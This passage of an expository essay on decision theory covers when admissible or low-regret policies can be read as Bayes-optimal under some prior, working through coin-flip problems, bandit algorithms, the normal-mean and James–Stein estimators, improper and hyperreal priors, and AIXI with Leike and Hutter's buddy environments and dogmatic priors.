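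With the extra flips, the majority rule earns about 0.98 in both environments. No policy can earn more than 1, so the rule is within 0.02 of optimal under every prior, and the range of priors for which it is exactly optimal matters much less. For someone who is 99 percent sure of environment 1, the best rule is to guess 2 only if at most two flips land heads, which gives an average error of about 0.003. Using the majority rule instead would lose them less than 0.017. With 21 flips, the majority rule errs less than once in a thousand trials on average, while the range for exact optimality is still 0.2 to 0.8.

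We can compare it with rules that require fewer heads before guessing environment 1.

| Heads needed to guess 1 | Error in environment 1 | Error in environment 2 | Priors for which the rule is optimal | Priors for which it is within 0.02 of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.2 to 0.8 | all |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0856 | 0.8 to 0.985 | 0.56 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.2618 | 0.985 to 0.999 | 0.87 to 1 |

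An agent that needs only four heads accepts many more errors in environment 2 in return for fewer in environment 1. An observer who allows for a shortfall of 0.02 can still conclude that the agent's behaviour fits only priors above 0.56. The same observer would learn nothing about the prior from an agent that follows the majority rule.

### Low regret fits every prior

The *regret* of a policy in an environment is how much less it earns there than the best policy for that environment. A policy with regret of at most ε in every environment is ε-Bayes for every prior. No rival can earn more than the best policy for an environment, so in each environment a rival earns at most ε more than this policy does. The rival's average payoff under any prior is therefore also at most ε higher.

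The converse also holds. If a policy is ε-Bayes for all priors, it is ε-Bayes for the prior that puts all its weight on any one environment, so the policy's regret in that environment is at most ε. Neither direction requires a hyperplane argument, randomisation or a finite class.

This makes it harder to infer an agent's beliefs from its competence. If no policy ε-dominates an agent's policy, at least one prior nearly rationalises its behaviour. An agent with low regret everywhere meets a much higher standard, but every prior nearly rationalises its behaviour, so its performance is no evidence for one prior over another. Only its remaining trade-offs, such as where it sets the threshold for a close vote, can still provide evidence about its prior. As the agent improves, the stakes in these trade-offs shrink, and an observer needs more data to distinguish them from mistakes.

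The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a long-run version of the result. It covers agents that discount future losses, in the limit as they become more patient. For a countable class of environments and a prior that gives each one positive weight, the agents' regret vanishes in every environment if and only if their average regret under the prior vanishes. So if average regret vanishes under one such prior, it vanishes under all of them.

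It is sometimes impossible for an agent to have low regret in every environment. The essay describes two environments in which the first move has permanent consequences. In the first environment, move A leads to the best payoffs for ever and move B to the worst, and in the second it is the reverse. No policy has low regret in both. Here an agent's choice reveals something about its prior, since with equal stakes it would choose A only if it gave the first environment a probability of at least one half. Choices can thus still provide evidence about priors when an agent has to gamble before it can learn.

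The small margin of error can also allow peculiar behaviour. In another of the essay's examples, one action is always worse than the other, whatever the agent observes. The class contains only environments in which the chance of each observation depends only on the current action. An agent takes the worse action while its observations alternate between two values, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. Even in the worst environment of the class, the pattern lasts little more than two turns on average, so the regret per turn over a long life is negligible. But in an environment outside the class where the observations always alternate, the agent never switches to the better action.

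An exactly Bayes-optimal agent would not do this if it were certain that its actions did not affect its observations, and if its prior gave some weight to an environment where every finite sequence of observations is possible. Switching to the better action at any point would then raise its expected payoff. The essay acknowledges that the example feels contrived and questions why anyone would end up with such an agent. The example still shows that low regret inside a class does not guarantee sensible behaviour outside it.

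### The worst case and the worst prior

A designer without a prior can look for the policy whose highest regret across environments is lowest. In the one-flip problem this minimax policy is "follow", with a regret of 0.2 in both environments. No policy does better, because a policy's payoffs in the two environments never add up to more than 1.6.

Now suppose environment 1 has prior probability *p*. The average regret is then *p* for "always 2", 1 − *p* for "always 1" and 0.2 for "follow". The lowest achievable average is the smallest of these three, which is never more than 0.2 and equals 0.2 for any *p* from 0.2 to 0.8. So the highest value of the lowest average regret, over all priors, is 0.2, the same as the lowest worst-case regret.

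*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives this equality for any finite set of environments from von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The players are the experimenter and Nature, as in Wald's version of the theory. For infinite sets, Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, use a more general theorem by Sion. Sion's theorem requires average regret to be continuous in the mixture of policies and in the prior. It also requires the set of policy mixtures or the set of priors to be compact (roughly, bounded and containing its own limits).

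A prior is called *least favourable* if the lowest average regret achievable under it is at least as high as under any other prior. When the equality holds and such a prior exists, a minimax policy is exactly Bayes-optimal for it, because the policy's average regret cannot exceed its highest regret, which equals the lowest average regret achievable under that prior. In that case, a designer who rejects priors and minimises worst-case regret still builds an agent that is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

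But this prior describes what makes the problem hard. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) conjectures that, when an agent must choose repeatedly between uncertain options, the least favourable prior makes the options as hard to tell apart as possible. Adusumilli (2021), in *Risk and Optimal Policies in Bandit Experiments*, works out a case with one unknown option and an alternative whose payoff is known to be 0. When the unknown option's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and the number of rounds, *n*, is large, the least favourable prior allows only two values for the option's mean payoff, about 1.7/√*n* with probability 0.415 and about −2.5/√*n* otherwise. If the mean were much further from 0, the agent would soon notice, and if it were closer, a mistake would reduce the agent's payoff only slightly.

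Both values depend on the number of rounds, so someone who sincerely held this prior would have to change their opinion of the option on hearing that the experiment would run longer. The prior is easier to read as Nature's best strategy in a game with a given number of rounds.

The link is weaker in reverse, because a policy can be Bayes-optimal for a least favourable prior and still have high worst-case regret. In the one-flip problem, a prior of 0.8 is least favourable and "always 1" is Bayes-optimal for it, but "always 1" has a regret of 1 in environment 2. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) contains a related warning about proofs that use the duality. Showing that each prior has an algorithm with low average regret bounds the worst-case regret that can be achieved, but it does not supply a single algorithm that achieves it.

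### Learning without a prior

In a *bandit problem*, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It has to weigh trying unfamiliar options against choosing the one that looks best so far. Some of the best-known algorithms for this problem use no prior.

*Upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) algorithms record how many times each option has been tried and its average payoff. They add a bonus to each average, larger for options with fewer tries, and choose the option with the highest total. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) traces the approach to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 and describes its principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

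Lattimore and Szepesvári introduce bandits with a machine that has two levers. After five pulls each, the left lever has paid $4 on average and the right one $2. Suppose an algorithm adds a bonus to each lever's average, equal to $10 divided by the square root of the number of times that lever has been pulled, and then pulls the lever with the higher total. The bonuses are equal at first, so it pulls left. If left keeps paying $4 on average, its total falls to $6.43 after 17 pulls, while the total for right is still $6.47. The algorithm then tries right again, without having assigned a probability to any environment.

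For *k* options that pay 0 or 1 and *n* rounds, a refined version called MOSS has regret of at most a constant times √(*kn*) in every environment. Because this bound holds in every environment, MOSS's average payoff per round is within a constant times √(*k*/*n*) of optimal under any prior, and the gap shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does have a prior, which it updates on the payoffs it sees. It picks each option with the posterior probability that it is the best. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that its average regret is at most 14√(*nk*) under whichever prior it uses, and that for some prior no algorithm can get below √(*nk*)/20. The guarantees for MOSS and Thompson sampling therefore grow at the same rate, although only Thompson sampling contains anything like a belief.

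Updating a prior does not guarantee competence either. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) examines options whose payoffs are normally distributed with unknown mean and variance. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior achieves the lowest possible long-run growth in regret, which is logarithmic in the number of rounds. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, its expected regret grows as a power of the number of rounds.

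We can check by hand whether either algorithm is exactly optimal in the smallest interesting case, which has two options and two rounds. The options give a reward of 1 with unknown probabilities *a* and *b*.

- UCB tries each option once, because its bonus for an untried option is unlimited. Its expected total is *a* + *b*.
- Thompson sampling with a uniform prior chooses at random in the first round. It repeats its choice with probability 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Its expected total is *a* + *b* + (*a* − *b*)²/6.
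- A third rule also starts at random, then stays with its option after a success and switches after a failure. Its expected total is *a* + *b* + (*a* − *b*)²/2.

The third rule does better than both algorithms whenever the options differ, and equally well when they don't. Both algorithms are therefore inadmissible here, and neither is Bayes-optimal for any full-support prior. The third rule is exactly Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior that Thompson sampling uses. An agent can follow it by remembering one choice and one result.

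This calculation covers only two rounds, and exact results for longer games are hard to obtain. In *Some Remarks on the Two-Armed Bandit* (1970), Fabius and Van Zwet proved that the two-option problem has an admissible minimax strategy, but they thought the algebra needed to find it was probably prohibitive with as few as five rounds.

Lattimore and Szepesvári ask readers to prove that every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior when payoffs are 0 or 1, whatever the number of options. This result is less informative than it looks, because a prior that is certain all the options are equally good makes every policy Bayes-optimal, admissible or not. Every policy earns the same when the options are equally good, so no policy ε-dominates any other in this class.

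Thompson sampling is not optimal because it experiments when it doesn't need to. *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem* (Feldman, 1962) proves that an experimenter who knows the two payoff distributions, but not which option has which, does best by always choosing the option more likely to be the better one. If the two chances of success are 0.8 and 0.2, pulling either option gives the same amount of information, so the agent gains nothing by trying the one that looks worse. When the posterior probability that one option is better is 0.8, Thompson sampling still tries the other one time in five.

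In longer experiments with normally distributed priors, Adusumilli finds that Thompson sampling generally has about twice the lowest possible average regret, and the standard version of MOSS does worse. But MOSS comes close to the optimum if its bonus is tuned to the prior and the options' payoffs are independent under that prior. The best bonus size is very sensitive to the prior, so choosing the bonus can shape behaviour much as choosing a prior would. An observer who measured how long such an agent persists with a disappointing option could estimate which priors would make that persistence nearly optimal, even if the designer had found the bonus size by trial and error.

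The resemblance breaks down when the options are related. Choosing an option with a lower upper bound than the others can then be optimal, because its payoff gives information about them. UCB never chooses such an option, because it treats each option separately.

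## Estimating an unknown mean: when infinitely many possibilities leave no proper prior

An agent must estimate an unknown quantity θ from a single instrument reading *X*, which is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1. The agent's loss is the square of its error. There is one environment for every real number θ, so a policy's expected losses now form a function of θ, called the risk function, instead of a list.

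The simplest policy is to report *X* itself. Its error is the instrument's error, so its risk is 1 in every environment. Duanmu and Roy mention it as a standard example of a policy that is admissible but not Bayes-optimal for any *proper* prior, meaning one whose total probability is 1. The word "proper" is unnecessary in a finite class, because any set of weights can be rescaled to add up to 1.

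### Why no proper prior fits

Under squared error, the best estimate after a reading *x* is the posterior mean. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability density of the reading *x* under the prior, which is an average of normal densities centred on the possible values of θ. Differentiating *m* gives

posterior mean = *x* + *m*′(*x*)/*m*(*x*).

A Bayesian therefore moves the estimate from the reading towards values where readings were more likely beforehand. For a Bayesian to report every reading unchanged, *m*′ would have to be zero everywhere, so *m* would be constant. But a constant *m* can't be a probability density, because the area under it over the whole line is either zero or infinite, not 1.

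However, proper priors can give estimates as close to *x* as we like. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the posterior mean is *x* multiplied by τ²/(1 + τ²), and its average risk is also τ²/(1 + τ²). The average risk of reporting *X* is higher by 1/(1 + τ²), which is 0.5 at τ = 1, about 0.01 at τ = 10 and about 0.0001 at τ = 100. At τ = 10, a reading of 3 gives a posterior mean of about 2.97.

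Statisticians define this kind of closeness in two ways. A policy is a *limit of Bayes rules* if the estimates of some sequence of Bayesians approach the policy's estimate for almost every reading. It is *extended Bayes* if, for every positive ε, it is ε-Bayes for some proper prior, which may change with ε. Wald introduced the second idea as "Bayes in the wide sense". Reporting *X* satisfies both definitions.

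An agent that reports *X* behaves like someone with very little advance information about θ. For any prior with mean 0 and variance *v*, normal or not, the estimate *vX*/(1 + *v*) has an average risk of *v*/(1 + *v*). Reporting *X* has an average risk of 1, which exceeds the optimum by at least 1/(1 + *v*). The same bound holds if the prior has a different mean. So if reporting *X* is within 0.01 of optimal for a prior, that prior must have a standard deviation of at least 9.95.

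Each normal prior in the sequence is an ordinary opinion about θ, but the agent's estimates give no reason to pick one of them. After a reading of 3, a person with τ = 10 estimates 2.97 and a person with τ = 1000 estimates almost exactly 3, a difference nobody would notice. Yet the two opinions can lead to opposite conclusions on another question. Suppose each person now also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that θ is exactly 0, and keeps the normal prior for the other case. After the same reading, the person with τ = 10 gives θ = 0 a probability of about 10 percent, and the person with τ = 1000 gives it about 92 percent. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, describe as a fact about limits: as the normal prior widens, the posterior concentrates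 on 0 whatever the reading.

### Blyth's method

Without a supporting prior, we need another way to show that no policy dominates reporting *X*. The usual method, from a 1951 theorem by Colin Blyth, uses the whole sequence of priors.

Suppose some rival policy dominated reporting *X*. In this problem, every policy with finite risk has a continuous risk function, so an advantage at one value of θ extends to an interval around it. Say the rival's risk is lower by at least 0.01 for every θ between −½ and ½. When τ is large, the normal prior gives that interval a probability of about 0.4/τ, so the rival's average advantage is at least about 0.004/τ. But no policy can beat reporting *X* by more than 1/(1 + τ²) on average, which is less than 0.004/τ once τ is above about 250, so no such rival exists. With a smaller advantage or a narrower interval, the contradiction still appears at a larger τ,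 because 1/τ² shrinks faster than 1/τ.

*Admissibility of solution estimators for stochastic optimization* (2019) gives the general condition for policies with continuous risk. For some sequence of priors, the policy's shortfall divided by the prior probability of any given open region must tend to zero. A shortfall that tends to zero isn't enough by itself, as the case of several unknown means will show.

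The same priors can be used to prove that reporting *X* is minimax. No policy can have an average risk below τ²/(1 + τ²), which approaches 1 as τ grows, so no policy can keep its highest risk below 1. In the game between the experimenter and Nature, however, Nature has no best strategy, because a wider prior is always slightly harder for the experimenter. This problem therefore has no least favourable prior like the one that supported a minimax policy in the coin problem.

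As in the hyperplane proof, the priors in Blyth's argument are only weights, and the agent need not hold any of them.

### Priors with infinite weight

The obvious candidate for the missing prior gives equal weight to intervals of equal length. Its total weight is infinite, so it is an *improper* prior. Bayes' rule still works mechanically. Multiplying the flat weights by the likelihood of a reading *x* and rescaling gives a normal posterior with mean *x* and variance 1, so the best estimate is *x*. According to Duanmu and Roy, Jerome Sacks introduced the term *generalised Bayes* in 1963 for policies obtained this way.

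A generalised Bayes policy is optimal only in that it chooses the best action after each observation. A Bayes policy, which uses a proper prior, also has the lowest average loss calculated before any observation. With the flat prior, that average is infinite for every policy, so it can't be used to rank them.

Arguably, the beliefs that count are those the agent holds after seeing data. After a reading of 3, the agent gives a probability of 95 percent to the interval from 1.04 to 4.96, and it could bet on that like anyone else. Before the reading, the flat prior does not define a probability that θ is positive. It can assign one bounded interval twice the weight of another, but it cannot assign a probability to either.

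An agent with an improper prior can still be dominated. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié recall an example by Stone and Dawid in which the weights are proportional to *e*^(*a*θ) for some number *a*. The generalised Bayes policy is to report *X* + *a*. Its risk is 1 + *a*², so reporting *X* dominates it unless *a* is 0.

They argue that the prior's impropriety is not the cause, because a proper prior can lead to the same policy if the losses change too. The prior becomes a normal distribution, proportional to *e*^(*a*θ − θ²/2), and the squared error is multiplied by *e*^(θ²/2). With *a* = 0, an agent that reports *X* might therefore have a standard normal prior and care far more about errors when θ is far from 0. This is the same trade between beliefs and stakes as in the coin problem, but here it turns an improper prior into a proper one. The product of prior and stakes is unchanged (flat when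 *a* = 0), so the average loss is still infinite. This is why a proper prior with full support can recommend *X* + *a* after every reading even though another policy dominates that one.

Some improper priors have a worse defect. In Mervyn Stone's Flatland example, the posterior probability of a certain event is higher than its sampling probability by a fixed margin, for every observation and in every environment. This is impossible with a proper prior, because the two probabilities must have the same average over everything that might happen. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that when an improper prior has this defect, its posteriors stay at least a fixed average distance from those of any proper prior, so it does not even approximate an opinion that someone could hold.

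The flat prior for a normal mean does much better. We can compare its posterior with that of a normal prior using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Averaged over the readings that the normal prior predicts, the divergence is ½ ln(1 + 1/τ²), which is about 0.005 at τ = 10 and tends to zero as τ grows. The flat prior therefore has as good a claim as any improper prior to count as an idealised belief.

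### Three or more unknown means

Suppose the agent takes one reading of each of *d* unrelated quantities, and its loss is the total squared error. Reporting the readings has a risk of *d* everywhere. Under independent normal priors of variance τ², its average risk exceeds the minimum by *d*/(1 + τ²), which tends to zero as τ² grows. The rule is therefore still a limit of Bayes rules and extended Bayes. The average divergence from the flat prior's posterior is *d* times its value for a single quantity, so it also tends to zero.

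Yet for *d* ≥ 3 the policy is inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed in 1956. In 1961 Willard James and Stein published an explicit policy that dominates it, which is to report

(1 − (*d* − 2)/‖*X*‖²) *X*,

where ‖*X*‖² is the sum of the squared readings. To find its risk, we expand the squared error and use integration by parts on the term that involves both the error and the correction. The result is *d* − (*d* − 2)² E[1/‖*X*‖²]. The second term is positive for every θ, so the risk is always below *d*. When all the means are 0, the expectation is 1/(*d* − 2) and the risk is 2. With ten quantities, that is 2 against 10.

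The James–Stein policy's gain over reporting the readings shrinks as the means move away from 0. When the vector of ten means is 100 from the origin, the gain is only about 0.006. For any fixed ε > 0, the gain is smaller than ε in some environments. This is how reporting the readings can be inadmissible and still extended Bayes.

The domination also depends on adding up the losses. For any single quantity, reporting its reading is admissible, so the James–Stein policy must do worse on that quantity for some values of the means. An observer who scored the ten estimates separately would find no policy that dominates reporting the readings.

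Blyth's condition fails with three or more quantities because the prior probability of a fixed region shrinks in proportion to 1/τ^*d*, faster than the shortfall, which shrinks in proportion to 1/τ². A rival could therefore have a real advantage that is too small on average to produce a contradiction. For *d* = 2, the probability and the shortfall both shrink in proportion to 1/τ², so their ratio does not tend to zero and the normal priors do not work, although Duanmu and Roy state that they do. Reporting the readings is still admissible for *d* = 2, but the proof requires a different sequence of priors.

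The James–Stein policy itself looks Bayesian. Someone with a normal prior of variance τ² would shrink every reading by the fraction 1/(1 + τ²). James and Stein's fraction, (*d* − 2)/‖*X*‖², averages exactly 1/(1 + τ²) under that prior, whatever τ is, so the policy behaves as if it estimated τ from the readings. With ten quantities and τ = 1, its average risk is 6, compared with 5 for the Bayesian who knows τ and 10 for reporting the readings unchanged.

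No proper prior makes the James–Stein policy optimal, although an observer might well conclude that this agent has a prior. The policy performs better than one that is a limit of Bayes rules, but Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi point out that other policies dominate it in turn. When ‖*X*‖² is below *d* − 2, for example, the multiplier is negative and the estimates have the wrong signs, so replacing the negative multiplier with zero improves the policy. In this problem each proper prior has essentially one Bayes-optimal policy, and a uniquely optimal policy cannot be dominated.

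### Conditions that restore the theorem

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove a complete class theorem for infinite classes under three conditions. The class must be compact, like an interval that includes both its endpoints. Risk functions must be continuous. The set of achievable risk functions must be closed from below, meaning it contains its lower boundary.

The proof still uses the hyperplane argument, but each point is now a function of θ. The hyperplane corresponds to a linear rule that assigns a number to every continuous function. By the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, every such rule on a compact class is a weighted sum or integral over the class, and rescaling the weights gives a prior. On the whole real line, some linear rules can't be written this way. One example is the rule that takes the limit of a function as θ goes to infinity, because no distribution over the real numbers puts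 all its weight "at infinity".

Compactness makes reporting *X* inadmissible rather than supplying a prior that would justify it. Suppose θ is known to lie between −10 and 10. The agent could then replace any reading outside that range with the nearest endpoint. This never increases its error and sometimes reduces it, so reporting *X* is inadmissible. The same is true if the range extends a million either way, although the agent would then almost never get a reading outside it. Whether the agent's policy is admissible therefore depends here on a boundary that the observer chose and that has almost no effect on the agent's results.

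Even when the class of possibilities is compact, an admissible policy may not be optimal under any proper prior if the risk is discontinuous. Duanmu and Roy construct an example in which an agent sees one flip of a coin and must estimate its chance of heads, which can be any number above 0 and up to 1, under squared error. They make the class compact by giving the coin that always lands heads the label 0 as well as the label 1, which makes the risk discontinuous at 0. Always answering 0 is admissible, since any other policy does worse for coins with a small enough chance of heads. But every possible coin has a positive chance of heads, so every posterior mean is positive, and answering 0 is not optimal under any proper prior.

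The closure condition prevents an endless series of improvements. In another of Duanmu and Roy's examples, there is only one environment, the agent names a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and its loss is that number. Naming half that number would always give a smaller loss, so no policy is admissible and none is Bayes-optimal. Polson and Zantedeschi show that for finite classes the set of achievable risks need not be closed, provided that for each limit of achievable risks, some policy does at least as well as that limit in every environment.

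Wald's theorems for compact classes required stronger forms of continuity, which the normal-mean problem does not satisfy. For classes that are not compact, he and later authors replaced the proper prior with something weaker. The table follows Duanmu and Roy's survey. Each row includes an example showing that the weaker property does not imply admissibility.

| What every admissible policy has | Main conditions | An inadmissible policy that also has it |
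|---|---|---|
| A sequence of proper priors whose Bayes rules converge to it (Wald, Le Cam, Brown) | Every observation is possible in every environment; the loss is strictly convex and grows without limit | Reporting three or more readings |
| An improper prior (Sacks, Brown, Berger and Srinivasan) | The observations come from an exponential family, such as normal readings or coin flips; the loss is strictly convex and grows without limit | Reporting *X* + *a* |
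| A finitely additive prior (Heath and Sudderth) | The loss is bounded; the agent may randomise | "Always 1" in the problem where the coin in environment 1 always lands heads |

In Brown's version of the first result, each prior in the sequence gives positive probability to only finitely many environments. So an admissible policy for an infinite class of environments is a limit of policies that are each optimal under such a prior. This is the closest the finite theorem comes to holding in general.

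The prior in the third row keeps its total at 1 by being only finitely additive, which means its probabilities must add up over finite collections of separate events but not over infinite sequences, as ordinary probabilities must. Such a prior can give the whole line a probability of 1 and every bounded interval a probability of 0. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defended finitely additive probabilities as legitimate opinions, but they can behave oddly. Suppose two positive whole numbers are drawn independently, and each particular number has probability 0. Whatever the first number is, learning it makes you almost certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are not. Learning the second instead makes you almost certain that the first is larger. You therefore know before seeing either number that learning one would lead you to the opposite conclusion from learning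 the other.

A sequence of widening priors can have both an improper limit and a finitely additive one. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié showed that the two are nearly unrelated, because we can change the sequence to give it any improper limit we like while keeping the same finitely additive limits. The improper limit describes the relative weights of ordinary values of θ, and the finitely additive one describes how probability escapes to infinity. Anyone who treats the limit as the agent's belief has to choose between the two.

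### Priors with infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and Roy keep the rules of probability and enlarge the number system instead. An *infinitesimal* is a number greater than zero but smaller than ½, ⅓, ¼ and every other positive real number. No real number is like this, but logicians have built a larger system, the *hyperreals*, that contains all the real numbers along with infinitesimals and infinite numbers. One construction represents each hyperreal by a sequence of real numbers and does arithmetic term by term. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … represents an infinitesimal, because its terms eventually fall below any positive real number. Its reciprocal 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number. (A further rule settles comparisons between sequences that keep overtaking each other.)

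The system is useful because of a *transfer principle*, which carries statements of elementary logic about the real numbers over to the hyperreals. If *K* is an infinite number, a normal prior with mean 0 and variance *K*² has total probability exactly 1. This single prior replaces the whole sequence. The earlier formula still applies, so reporting *X* falls short of the optimum by 1/(1 + *K*²), which is infinitesimal.

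Duanmu and Roy's main theorem covers every problem in which policies have finite risk. A policy is *extended admissible* if no other policy ε-dominates it for any positive ε. They prove that a policy is extended admissible exactly when its nonstandard extension, the same rule applied to hyperreal quantities, is within an infinitesimal of Bayes-optimal for some hyperreal prior. The class needn't be compact, and the risk functions needn't be continuous.

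The proof treats the infinite case like the finite one. In a large enough hyperreal system, a list whose length is an infinite whole number can contain every ordinary environment, and all the elementary rules for finite lists still hold for it, so the hyperplane theorem applies. For each finite set of rival policies and each margin 1/*n*, some hyperplane separates the rivals' mixtures from the risks that would improve on the policy by that margin in every environment. A property called *saturation* then guarantees that one hyperplane does this for all finite sets of rivals and all margins at once, and its normal is the prior.

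Compactness lets us round the hyperreal prior to an ordinary one, because every hyperreal environment in a compact class lies infinitely close to an ordinary environment. If risks are continuous, the rounding changes average risks only by an infinitesimal, and an infinitesimal gap between two real numbers must be zero. Duanmu and Roy use this to prove that, for compact classes with continuous risks, a policy is extended admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal for an ordinary proper prior. The rounding fails on the whole line because the prior with variance *K*² puts almost all its probability on infinite values of θ, which have no ordinary value nearby.

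The main theorem allows an infinitesimal shortfall, so it also supplies a prior for the agent that reports ten readings. Under normal priors with variance *K*², the James–Stein policy's average advantage is 8/(1 + *K*²), which is infinitesimal when *K* is infinite, so the theorem ignores it. In *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) proved a sharper version that detects such differences. If the agent may randomise, a policy is admissible exactly when no other ordinary policy does better, even infinitesimally, on average under some prior that gives every ordinary environment a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal. Such a prior exists for the agent that reports one reading but not for the agent that reports ten. They also showed that a nonstandard form of Blyth's method can in principle prove the admissibility of any admissible policy.

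Duanmu and colleagues deny that their hyperreal priors are a "weakened notion of prior", like improper ones. A hyperreal prior has total probability 1, policies can be ranked by their averages under it, and it obeys Bayes' rule. Anyone willing to call a normal prior with τ = 1000 a belief may find it hard to object to a larger τ. Duanmu and Roy describe such priors as "extreme statements of uncertainty", which fits an agent that relies entirely on its instrument.

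But an agent that really had the prior with variance *K*² would be almost certain, before the reading, that θ is more than a million away from 0, and any reading that an actual instrument could show would astonish it. People who report what their instruments show do not expect such extreme values. The agent's estimates also cannot reveal which prior it has, because the shortfall is still infinitesimal if *K* is doubled or the prior is centred on 5 instead of 0.

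## All computable environments: when every policy passes the test

In the problems so far, the observer knew what kind of environment the agent faced, and only a number or a label was unknown, such as a mean or the bias of a coin. A general-purpose agent can't assume that much structure. Researchers who study such agents often let the class contain every environment that a computer program could simulate, and an agent that did well across all of these would seem to be as competent as an agent can be. However, each added environment is another in which a policy might do better than the alternatives, and in this class every policy is admissible.

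### An agent with a prior over programs

At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probability of each percept, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. A policy's value is the expected weighted average of its rewards, where the weights discount later rewards and have a finite sum. If the weights are zero after some step *m*, the agent has a finite lifetime.

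The class of computable environments is countable because programs can be listed. A proper prior can therefore give every environment a positive weight, so the improper priors of the normal-mean problem are unnecessary. A common choice, following Occam's razor, gives an environment a weight of about 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long then gets about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 30 bits.

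The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the name *AIXI* to the agent that maximises expected reward under such a prior. AIXI is Bayesian by construction. No program can compute its policy exactly, but it is a useful ideal. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that such an agent is admissible, which he calls "Pareto-optimal". The proof is the same as for the easy direction of the finite theorem, and it still works here because the prior gives every environment positive weight.

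Hutter called admissibility a necessary condition for an optimal agent and also proved a stronger result. If a rival does worse than the agent in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss multiplied by the first environment's weight divided by the other's. This bound can be too loose to rule anything out. For example, it would allow a rival that loses 0.001 in the 20-bit environment to gain up to 1 in the 30-bit environment, which is no restriction because no policy's value exceeds 1.

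### Buddy environments

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that every policy is admissible, including AIXI. To prove this, they assume that some rival dominates a policy π, then construct an environment where the rival does worse than π.

1. If the rival dominates π, the two policies have different values somewhere. So there is a history that both can produce, after which they choose different actions while rewards still count. Take the shortest such history, *h*, and let *a* be the action that π chooses next.
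2. Define an environment that returns the percepts in *h* up to that point. If the agent then chooses *a*, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it chooses anything else, it receives 0 at every later step.
3. Both policies earn the same rewards during *h*. Afterwards π earns the maximum and the rival earns nothing, so π has the higher value here.
4. The new environment is computable, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action. This is true even if no program can compute π as a whole.
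5. The class therefore contains an environment where the rival does worse than π, so the rival does not dominate π.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Different rivals may require different buddy environments, but at least one exists for every rival that differs from π in value. The argument also works for randomised policies, because at the first history where the action probabilities differ, π must choose some action with higher probability than the rival does, and the buddy environment can reward that action.

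One agent always presses the left button. Another starts with the right button, compares the two, and keeps whichever gives more reward. The second agent does at least as well in the long run in most environments that anyone would think of. But the class of computable environments also includes one that gives reward forever if the first press is on the left, and never gives any otherwise.

Similarly, opposing the flip in the coin problem became admissible once Demski's version included worlds where heads coincided with environment 2. The class of all computable environments includes, for any policy, a world where that policy does well.

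Every policy is still admissible if we restrict the class to environments with finitely many hidden states, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many. The theorem also holds for larger classes, since adding environments does not remove the buddies.

### A prior that repeats the policy

As in bandit problems, a prior that is certain the agent's choices make no difference makes every policy optimal, but it gives zero weight to every environment where they matter. Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* has full support and still favours a chosen policy π, provided π is computable.

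The construction starts with an ordinary mixture over all environments, such as AIXI's, and gives extra weight to one particular environment. As long as the agent follows the policy π, this environment produces each percept with exactly the probability that the ordinary mixture assigns to it. After the agent first deviates from π, it gives zero reward forever. The added environment has weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture has weight ε/2, for some small positive ε. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.91 and 0.09 when ε = 0.1.

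By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the ratio of these weights only if the added environment and the mixture give it different probabilities. They never do as long as the agent follows π, so the weights are still 0.91 and 0.09 after a million steps. The weights of individual environments *within* the ordinary mixture do change, so the agent's forecasts of what π will earn improve, but nothing it sees can change its opinion about what would happen if it did something else.

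If the agent deviates from π, its expected reward is zero in the added environment and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so deviating is worth at most 0.09. If it continues with π, the two components give the same predictions, so continuing is worth π's expected reward under the ordinary mixture. If that is more than 0.1, following π is the only optimal choice.

A single deviation could refute the dogma, since any percept other than the expected punishment would reduce the added environment's weight to zero. But the agent never deviates, because it expects to lose more reward than the test could gain it. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A policy that gets one bit in three right earns 1/3 per bit on average, and a dogmatic AIXI will keep to it, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. An agent that cared only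 about the next reward would learn to predict the sequence, because threats to later rewards would not affect its choices.

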